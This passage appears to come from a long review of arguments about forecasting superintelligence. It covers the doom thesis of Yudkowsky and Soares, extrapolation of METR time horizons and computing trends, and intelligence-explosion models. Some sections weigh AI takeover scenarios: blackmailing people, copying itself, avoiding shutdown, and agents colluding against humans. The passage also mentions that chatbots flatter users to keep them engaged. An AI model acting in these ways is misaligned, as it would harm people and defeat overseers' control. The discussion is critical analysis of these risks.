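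In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for its easy calls. One, set in 1975, is that future chess programs will not throw away their queens. Another, set in 2006, is that a superintelligence will be able to predict how proteins fold in carefully chosen cases. These examples illustrate the idea, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose them with hindsight, so they don't show how often easy calls come true. The book also includes an easy call that would have been wrong. In 1972, it would have been that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her airliner broke up about ten kilometres above the ground, but she survived.

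To conclude that an agent will achieve its goal, a forecaster has to know what the goal is. Greater ability also has to be enough to win the contest, and the agent's advantage has to be large enough to outweigh luck and any advantages its opponents start with. These conditions hold when Stockfish plays chess against a novice, but they might not hold for a superintelligence.

### When nobody knows the goal

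Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who appeal to an AI's goal are assuming what they need to prove. These people may say that they need not predict the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, because they know the move will bring the program closer to winning. But to reason this way about a future AI, they must know its goal. If "goal" is just shorthand for what the AI tends to bring about, they have to predict its behaviour before they can name the goal.

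If the AI learned its goal in training, a forecaster may have misread that goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze. When it leaves the maze and finds red paint, it starts covering the ground with it, because it had actually learned to prefer red. They grant that a goal written directly into the system would solve the problem, but the most promising AI systems have no such goal.

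One reply is that a forecaster can predict a good deal without knowing the final goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy, materials and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any purpose. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence. If it holds, it supports Bostrom's prediction about space, since more matter and energy would help with almost any large project.

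Yudkowsky's own reply uses what he calls antipredictions. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he predicts that if people meet aliens, the aliens will have no sense of humour. He is only predicting that an unknown mind will fall outside the small set of possible minds that have a sense of humour, though the prediction sounds very specific. By the same reasoning, predicting that an unknown mind will not share human values takes no special knowledge.

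The strength of an antiprediction depends on how one counts the possibilities. Yudkowsky also argues that it would be unremarkable for an AI to go from below the human level to far above it within a week, because a week contains 10⁴⁹ Planck times, a tiny unit of time used in physics. But to someone who counts in years, "within a week" is a remarkably specific prediction. Counting possible minds raises the same difficulty, because developers do not pick minds at random.

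Collier, in *More Was Possible*, points out that developers train the most capable systems on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She adds that when these systems have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been very alien. Chatbots, for instance, flatter their users because it keeps them coming back. Kraus notes that evolution, which the book relies on heavily, had no engineer who could stop the process, run tests and make changes. Collier agrees that today's techniques may not work on much more capable systems. None of this guarantees good goals, but it does mean that a forecaster cannot work out the odds of them simply by counting possible goals.

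Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that nobody can predict even whether a highly intelligent system's behaviour will stay within safe bounds. If a simple procedure could do this, they argue, the system could run it on itself and learn how its own deliberation would end before deliberating. They think no intelligent system can do that with certainty. But a less-than-certain forecast may be good enough, and a system that knows the outcome may still have to work out the steps. If Stockfish were given the information that it was going to win, it would still have to search for every move.

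### Whether the world is enough like chess

Greater ability does not help in every contest. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The entry adds that a program could still win by finding a way to reach the internet and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. A game may be simple, but the computer playing it is part of a much more complicated world, where a capable agent has more ways to win.

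The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this complexity also makes winning harder. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI), he calls chess a poor model because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and biologists have neither advantage. He quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that nobody could predict the specifics of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, "no matter how clever you are". Yet they guess that a superintelligence could master DNA well enough to design new life forms in under a week. Lee expects it to need real experiments, which are slow and often surprising.

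Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data and simulations than people do. They expect it to design technology that works despite its remaining uncertainty, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people.

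Chess also gives both sides equal forces, so a small difference in ability can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. People can beat chess engines that start with enough pieces missing, and have beaten strong Go programs with unusual play, so even a much more able player can lose. Lee also points to the physicists and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War. None of them gained much political power, because their ideas were useless without the resources that Allied leaders controlled.

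Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire resources by paying or blackmailing people and by copying itself. According to AI Frontiers, they mention a language model with an account on the social network X, whose followers' donations have left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This is evidence that an AI can get money by asking for it. But $50 million is tiny compared with even a small country's budget, so the example doesn't show whether an AI could get enough.

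### More than one superintelligence

A person can avoid being badly beaten by Stockfish by running her own copy and playing the moves it recommends. Lee puts her chances at about even, which is what the Elo formula gives for players with equal ratings. He therefore thinks it misleading to ask how much more intelligent the best AI will be than people, because that AI would face people advised by the second-best AI, and he expects rival laboratories to be only a few months apart.

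Kraus argues that by the time a full superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, many of which would have reasons to stop any one agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep these agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus answers that this assumes alignment will fail everywhere, and that even imperfect control over the agents might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

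Competition makes it harder to predict which AI would come out ahead, but it may not make the outcome for people harder to predict. Humans constantly compete with one another, and this has done little to protect orangutans. The comparison is imperfect because orangutans did not build or train the humans who compete for their land.

Collier thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain only if they assume that a single AI will pull far ahead of everyone very quickly, which the book barely defends. She notes that even supporters of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, expect several competing AIs to become more capable over several years, which would give people many chances to catch dangerous behaviour and take precautions. Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of her review, said that his argument does not depend on a fast rise. A slow rise could still end in disaster,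 but it is much harder to be certain that people would fail at every stage.

### How confident the easy call can be

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Suppose such a forecast requires three independent conditions to hold. To be 99.5% sure of the conclusion, a forecaster would have to be about 99.8% sure of each condition. If she were 80% sure of each, which is still fairly confident, she could be only about 51% sure of the conclusion.

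Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI would have many ways of winning and would need only one to work. If it had ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, there would be an 89% chance that at least one worked. But the ways are probably not independent, because all ten would fail if the AI never wanted to defeat people or if people caught it early.

Several reviewers who take the danger seriously think the book is overconfident. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) recommended the book to a general audience but was not persuaded by its thesis, because it did not answer what he considered crucial counterarguments. Quirk agreed that machines will eventually far exceed people and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He was less sure that it would choose to, but he thought nobody should build one whether the chance was 10%, 50% or 90%.

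The philosopher Will MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 40% in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present safety work is insufficient, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, especially when future AI systems may help with the research. Another commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. That is a fair challenge to people who think the danger is negligible, but it is a weak objection to MacAskill, whose range allows for a 40% chance of takeover.

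The logarithmic score, on which lower is better, shows the difference between them. If someone builds a superintelligence and it does not kill everyone, a forecaster who gave extinction 99.5% will score 5.30, while one who gave it 40% will score 0.51. If it does kill everyone, the forecasts will never be scored. A forecaster can accept the argument about Stockfish and still side with MacAskill, because she can be confident that a superintelligence would win a fight against humanity without knowing how likely the fight is.

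## The view that measured trends continue past the human level

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, some optimists give dates for superintelligence. They measure how fast some quantity has been improving, assume it will continue at a similar rate, and calculate when it will reach a level they consider important. Their forecasts depend on the trend lasting and on that level mattering as much as they think, but not on a theory of what a superintelligence would want.

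### From computing power to a year

In 1998 Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had objected to Vinge's word "singularity", estimated when computers would match the brain. He started with the retina, because scientists understood it better than most nervous tissue. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second for the whole retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated that a computer would need to run 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second to match it.

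The best desktop computers of the time ran about a billion instructions per second, so they had to become 100,000 times faster to match Moravec's estimate for the human brain. That takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months per doubling. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. He expected intelligence to come with it, because AI programs had tended to improve as researchers got faster computers.

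The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that such trends continue because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary, each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate rises. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, and then a new method takes over. Kurzweil treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, governed by the same law.

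In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by about 2020. By the mid-2040s, he expected the same amount to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to ten billion brains. If people were then spending a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases would have a billion times the combined capacity of all human brains. He therefore dated the singularity to 2045.

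Kurzweil's date depends heavily on the rising growth rate. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes 33 doublings, and completing them in 25 years requires one every nine months. At a steady 18 months per doubling, the increase would take 50 years and the date would be 2070. The date also depends on the threshold he chose. An exponential curve has no special point, and someone who thought a thousandfold advantage was enough would have picked an earlier year.

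Errors in estimating the brain's computing power affect the forecast much less. If Moravec's estimate were 100 times too low, computers would need fewer than seven extra doublings, a delay of about ten years. Kurzweil used this argument against critics who thought he had underestimated the brain.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. A graphics card costing a few thousand dollars now performs around 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, although these are not quite equivalent to the instructions he counted. But such a card is not enough to produce a humanlike mind. Developers train the leading AI systems in data centres full of far more powerful chips, at a cost that Moravec's calculation did not include. He extrapolated the price of computing, but had to guess how much intelligence a given amount of computing would produce.

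### Extending the length of tasks

Many forecasters now avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can do. Their favourite measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

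METR pays experts to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. p is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Forecasters plot the horizons of successive AI systems on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, draw a line through them, and extend it.

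According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023.

A month of expert work, counted as 167 hours, is 14 times Opus 4.6's horizon, or 3.8 doublings. AI would manage it in June 2027 at the faster doubling time and in February 2028 at the slower one.

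Errors in the measured horizons have little effect on such dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the recorded times for humans to complete the tasks could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It might change more if METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

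The shape of the curve is a bigger problem. METR compared three shapes using AI systems released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* nevertheless describes an infinite horizon as plausible. Newer systems' success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, and if that trend continued until success rates did not fall with task length at all, the horizon would have no limit. But the data are noisy, and the post recommends extrapolating the trend in the horizons themselves.

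### A random walk with drift

None of these dates has a tested margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to calculate one for forecasts of a technology's cost and checked it against historical data.

They begin with the logarithm of the cost, y. In their simplest model, each year's value is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Solar panels had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, so their cost fell by about 10% in a typical year but often fell by much more or less. This differs from drawing a straight line through the data, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure. In a random walk, the cost does not return to the old line, and a bad year raises the forecast for every later year.

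Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years. Her error in the logarithm of the cost has

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from her imperfect estimate of the drift, and it grows with the square of the distance because a small error in the slope takes her further off course each year. (The formula treats K as known. Having to estimate K as well makes the errors somewhat larger, especially when m is small.)

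With K = 0.15 and 20 years of data, the variance at ten years is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.34. Its square root is 0.58, and e^0.58 is about 1.8, so the real cost should be within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Future shocks, τ | Uncertain drift, τ²/m | One standard deviation, simple model | One standard deviation, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
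| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | factor of 3.7 | factor of 5.8 |

With a steady drift, solar panels would become about 20 times cheaper in 30 years, a much larger change than the uncertainty factor of 3.7. Even if their cost were one standard deviation above the forecast, they would cost less than a fifth of what they did at the start. In a forecast of when panels will reach a given cost, a factor of 3.7 corresponds to about 13 years of progress.

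### How well the error bars held up

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They then made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each using only the previous five yearly changes in cost, and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later.

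The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, much as the simple formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so a forecaster who relied on the formula would have been overconfident. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress makes another more likely. When they allowed for this, the error bars fitted well. They chose the strength of the correlation between successive shocks to match the errors, which helped the fit, but they used a single value for all 53 technologies and every forecast length.

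Progress was also slightly slower than predicted over the longest forecast horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Beyond that, there was evidence of a real bias, though it came from fewer technologies.

Their choice of technologies probably makes the record look better than it should. They used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, and left out 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

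Using another well-known trend would not have helped much. Under Wright's law, cost falls with the total number of units produced, and under the generalised Moore's law that Farmer and Lafond used, it falls with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same direction and a similar size, so if both laws give the same date, that is only weak evidence that the date is right.

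### If the process changes

All these error bars depend on the assumption that the process that generated the past data will continue with the same drift and volatility. A sceptic can object that superintelligence would make this assumption false.

Farmer and Lafond give good evidence that ordinary changes are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Several of their technologies had clear breaks in trend, and their measured errors include the forecasts made before those breaks. The evidence is weaker for superintelligence, because people did the research behind all 53 technologies, so the data cannot show how large a break to expect when machines take over the research.

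METR's trend has already sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. AI's contribution to AI research may instead speed growth up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress to that contribution.

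Some forecasters who extended the older trend have underestimated progress. The forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. About a month later, METR measured Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from there, it would reach nearly 70 hours by the end of the year.

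A forecast of AI's time horizon on tasks it must do without writing out its reasoning was too low. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Using data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median prediction that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks, but even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

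These forecasters predicted change too late, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts predicted it slightly too early, so a trend forecaster can't correct her dates by always moving them in the same direction. She can widen her range, and the formula gives one reason to do so. METR's record covers about seven years. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term for future shocks is 10 and the term for uncertain drift is 10²/7, or about 14. More than half the variance would therefore come from not knowing the underlying rate, even if that rate never changed.

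### What the number stands for

Even a correct forecast of a time horizon may be of little help in predicting what AI will do to the world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human times come from people new to the work, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and less definite standards of success. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* adds that human maintainers rejected half the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a software benchmark.

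METR has tried to include more of this untidy work. In November it published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

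Equal steps on the graph may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding is a reason to be careful about what each doubling means, particularly for long tasks, where METR has less data. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* had measured human times, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

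Past the human level, a more basic problem is that the measure's unit is the time a person needs, and a task that no person can do has no such time. Researchers could ask how long a large team would need, but for some discoveries nobody would know. The trend can help forecast when AI will match experts on long projects, but it cannot be extended indefinitely to abilities that people lack.

The price of computing can still be measured past the human level, since a calculation costs something whether or not a person could do it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think that trends in computing power are informative because they follow from the economics of hardware. Leading AI benchmarks, by contrast, often become too easy within two years of release. Forecasters can therefore track computing power and its price for longer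 than benchmark scores, but these are a poorer guide to what machines will be able to do.

### The quantity about to peak

Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, argued that people who project trends focus on whichever quantity is about to peak. This seems plausible, since fast growth attracts attention and few things can grow fast for long.

World population growth is an example of a long trend that did not continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, though they did not expect an infinite number of people. The growth rate had been rising for centuries, but it peaked within the decade. Sandberg mentions that population had stopped following the curve by the 1970s. When the date passed last month, a little over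 eight billion people were alive.

A forecaster may not see a peak coming. Sandberg gives an equation for growth towards a ceiling C:

X′ = r(C − X)X

When X is small, this looks exponential. When X has reached a tenth of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90% of what it was at first, and noisy data could easily hide that drop. Yet X can increase only tenfold more, or 3.3 doublings. At METR's recent rate, exponential growth would take 14 months to cover that.

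METR says its data show no sign of growth slowing. METR does not fit a curve with a ceiling, because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. This is a sound reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means the data cannot rule one out.

Kurzweil's answer is to choose a broader quantity, such as computing per dollar. Processor clock speeds rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then levelled off at a few billion cycles a second, so anyone extending that trend would have been badly wrong. But chip makers began putting more processors on each chip, and computing per dollar kept improving. Kurzweil had expected new methods to replace old ones in this way, and he traced computing through several earlier technologies, including relays and vacuum tubes, to show that it had happened before.

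This reply is strong when a broad trend has continued through several changes of method, as the trend in the price of computing has. It is much weaker for METR's time horizons, which cover only seven years. Even for computing, past replacements do not guarantee that another will be ready when the current method reaches its limit. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts slightly overestimated progress, which suggests that Chislenko had identified a real tendency, though a mild one among the technologies they kept in their data.

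## The view that progress would not run away

A forecaster can expect AI to pass the human level without expecting the runaway progress that Good called an intelligence explosion. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on METR's graph, whereas an explosion would curve upwards more and more steeply. Some sceptics accept that machines may one day match people at nearly all intellectual work, and doubt only that progress would then accelerate.

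### From one machine to the next

Chalmers set out Good's argument step by step. He had in mind a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, and thought that a series of smaller steps could lead to it. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. People will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than they are.
2. Because it is more intelligent, it will be better than they were at designing intelligent machines, so it can build one more intelligent than itself.
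3. The same holds for every machine that follows.
4. Unless something stops the series, it will lead to a machine far beyond any person.

Whether progress runs away depends on how much each machine improves on its designer. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 73rd will be a thousand times as intelligent as the people who began the series. But if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be 22% more intelligent than those people, although each is still more intelligent than its designer.

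Chalmers therefore needed to assume that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. He listed diminishing returns among the reasons this assumption could be false.

### How a small disagreement becomes a large one

A simple equation shows how much depends on that assumption:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the capability of AI, c sets the pace at the start, and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If k is exactly 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If k is above 1, the percentage rises as AI improves, which is an intelligence explosion. If k is below 1, the percentage falls. With c at 0.5 a year and I starting at 1, AI would need this many years to improve by various amounts:

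| k | Twofold | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 122 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With k at 1.5, capability would become infinite after four years. That is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, though it might hold long enough for a thousandfold rise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad reports that two advocates of the hypothesis set their minimum for a singularity at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

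Two researchers could agree about today's AI and its current pace and still give dates more than a century apart, because one thinks k is 1.5 and the other thinks it is 0.5. If each is certain of their own figure, each will give a narrow range of dates, and at least one will be badly overconfident. A third forecaster might give 0.5, 1 and 1.5 a one-in-three chance each. Her median time for the thousandfold rise would be about 14 years, but she would have to leave a one-in-three chance that it takes 122 years. Her average would be 47 years, though none of the three values of k gives that figure.

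Early data will not help her much. The first doubling takes 1.2 to 1.7 years for every value of k in the table, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference. The second doubling is more informative, because it takes 0.8 years if k is 1.5, 1.4 years if k is 1 and 2.3 years if k is 0.5.

There is no agreed unit for I, which makes k hard to measure. A chess program's Elo rating rises by 400 points each time its odds of winning increase tenfold, so exponential growth in the odds appears as linear growth in the ratings. Thorstad raises a similar problem with computing power. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes about 33 million times as powerful in fifty years. He thinks anyone who says that machines have become 33 million times as intelligent should explain what they mean by intelligence.

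### Ideas that get harder to find

In 1998 Hanson objected that designers find the easy improvements first. A more intelligent machine would be a better designer, but the improvements left for it would be harder. If the amount of research AI can do grows as I^a, and the research needed for each further percentage gain grows as I^b, then k in the equation is 1 + a − b. Progress runs away if the research AI can do grows faster than the research needed, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

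Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the later ones take hours or days. He points out that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. He thinks this happened because researchers had already found the easy drugs and the easy improvements to farming, not because the researchers got worse.

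His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen.

All of this is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. It is weaker evidence that k is below 1, because in most of these fields, as with Farmer and Lafond's technologies, people did the research and the product did none of it. Better heart drugs and wheat varieties, for example, do not make people better at chemistry or plant breeding.

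The figures for chips can also support the view that progress would run away. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If AI did chip research, and each doubling of computing power let it do more than 14% more of that research, progress would speed up. That increase should be easy to reach, since twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI. But the calculation assumes that only research limits chip progress, which leaves out the factories. Thorstad could also answer that doubling computing power does not double intelligence.

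Yudkowsky used evolution to make a different reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to those of apes, but only a few million to get from the ancestor humans share with chimpanzees to humans. If improvements had become steeply harder to find, the last stretch should have been the slowest. When the two debated the subject, Hanson answered that humans owe much of their success to a growing stock of shared knowledge. Humans had brains like today's for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The history of evolution is therefore a reason to doubt that k is very low, but it does not provide an estimate of k.

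Thorstad also objects to how much growth the proponents assume. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Many proponents therefore assume faster growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary and would give them a low probability until someone provides the extraordinary evidence he says they need.

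He is right that proponents carry the burden of proof for a specific curve such as Bostrom's. But he also writes that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". To claim that, a forecaster needs to be nearly certain that k is below 1 or that something will stop the process early. Data on drugs, crops and chips can't provide that certainty, for the same reason they can't show that k is above 1.

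### Work that cannot be hurried

The philosopher Max More, another commentator in Hanson's 1998 symposium, expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. He thought superintelligence could speed up progress greatly but would need the cooperation of companies, regulators, courts and slow-moving people. It would also need to build factories, which takes time however good the plans are.

This objection can be strong, because when a machine speeds up part of a job, the part it can't speed up soon accounts for nearly all the time. For example, a new drug might take two years in the laboratory and eight in trials. Even if AI cut the laboratory time to nothing, the drug would still take eight years, so progress would be only 25% faster.

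Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the case about institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). (They are also sceptical of putting probabilities on such outcomes.) They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and people's adoption of the products. Each happens at its own pace, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

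They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but when researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor are not predicting that AI will be unimportant. Electricity was a normal technology in their sense, and it changed nearly everything.

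Proponents reply that AI research itself needs few of these slow steps. Researchers write code and run experiments on computers, no regulator has to approve each result, and only the laboratory that finds an improvement has to adopt it. So capability could grow very fast inside a few companies while hospitals and factories changed slowly. This is a good reply to the claim that slow adoption rules out an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the world outside those companies would change quickly. More's point about factories would still apply to most of what a superintelligence might want to make.

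Experiments are the main bottleneck inside a laboratory because they use scarce, expensive chips. A thousand AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas on might achieve little more than ten. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is therefore how far good judgement can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast based on Good's argument is *AI 2027*, the scenario Collier mentioned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published it in April 2025 through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. In March 2027 of the scenario, a company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows around the end of that year.

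The forecasters dated these steps by estimating how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then dividing by how much AI would be speeding up research by then. They put this multiplier at 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for an AI better than the best human researchers. A step that would take people ten years would take two years with a multiplier of 5 and less than five months with a multiplier of 25. The multipliers were judgements, since nobody had a superhuman coder to measure.

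Another of their models predicted when the superhuman coder itself would arrive by extending the trend in time horizons. One version assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an unlimited number of doublings takes only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years. The starting horizon therefore has little effect on the arrival date. An AI that needs ten doublings to reach the target gets there in 29 months, while one with a horizon a billion times shorter needs forty doublings and gets there in 44 months.

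That is a serious fault in a model meant to use the present state of AI as evidence. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model, but kept the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. They argued that beyond some point an AI may need no new skills to do longer tasks, much as someone who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one.

Their dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's own median had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, largely because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the model to estimate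 when AI will do nearly all AI research.

Revising a forecast in light of new evidence is reasonable, but if one revision can move the date by three years, a range only two or three years wide would have been overconfident. The group moved its dates later and then earlier, so the revisions are not evidence that its forecasts tend to err in one direction. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent experts look for ways such models fail, as they do with climate models, and compare the predictions with events as they happen.

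### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until this year, the forecasters had little to compare their multipliers with. In early 2025, METR found in an experiment that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When it tried again with newer tools, programmers left out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, so METR (2026) considered its new estimate of how much AI helped probably too low. This method becomes less useful as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

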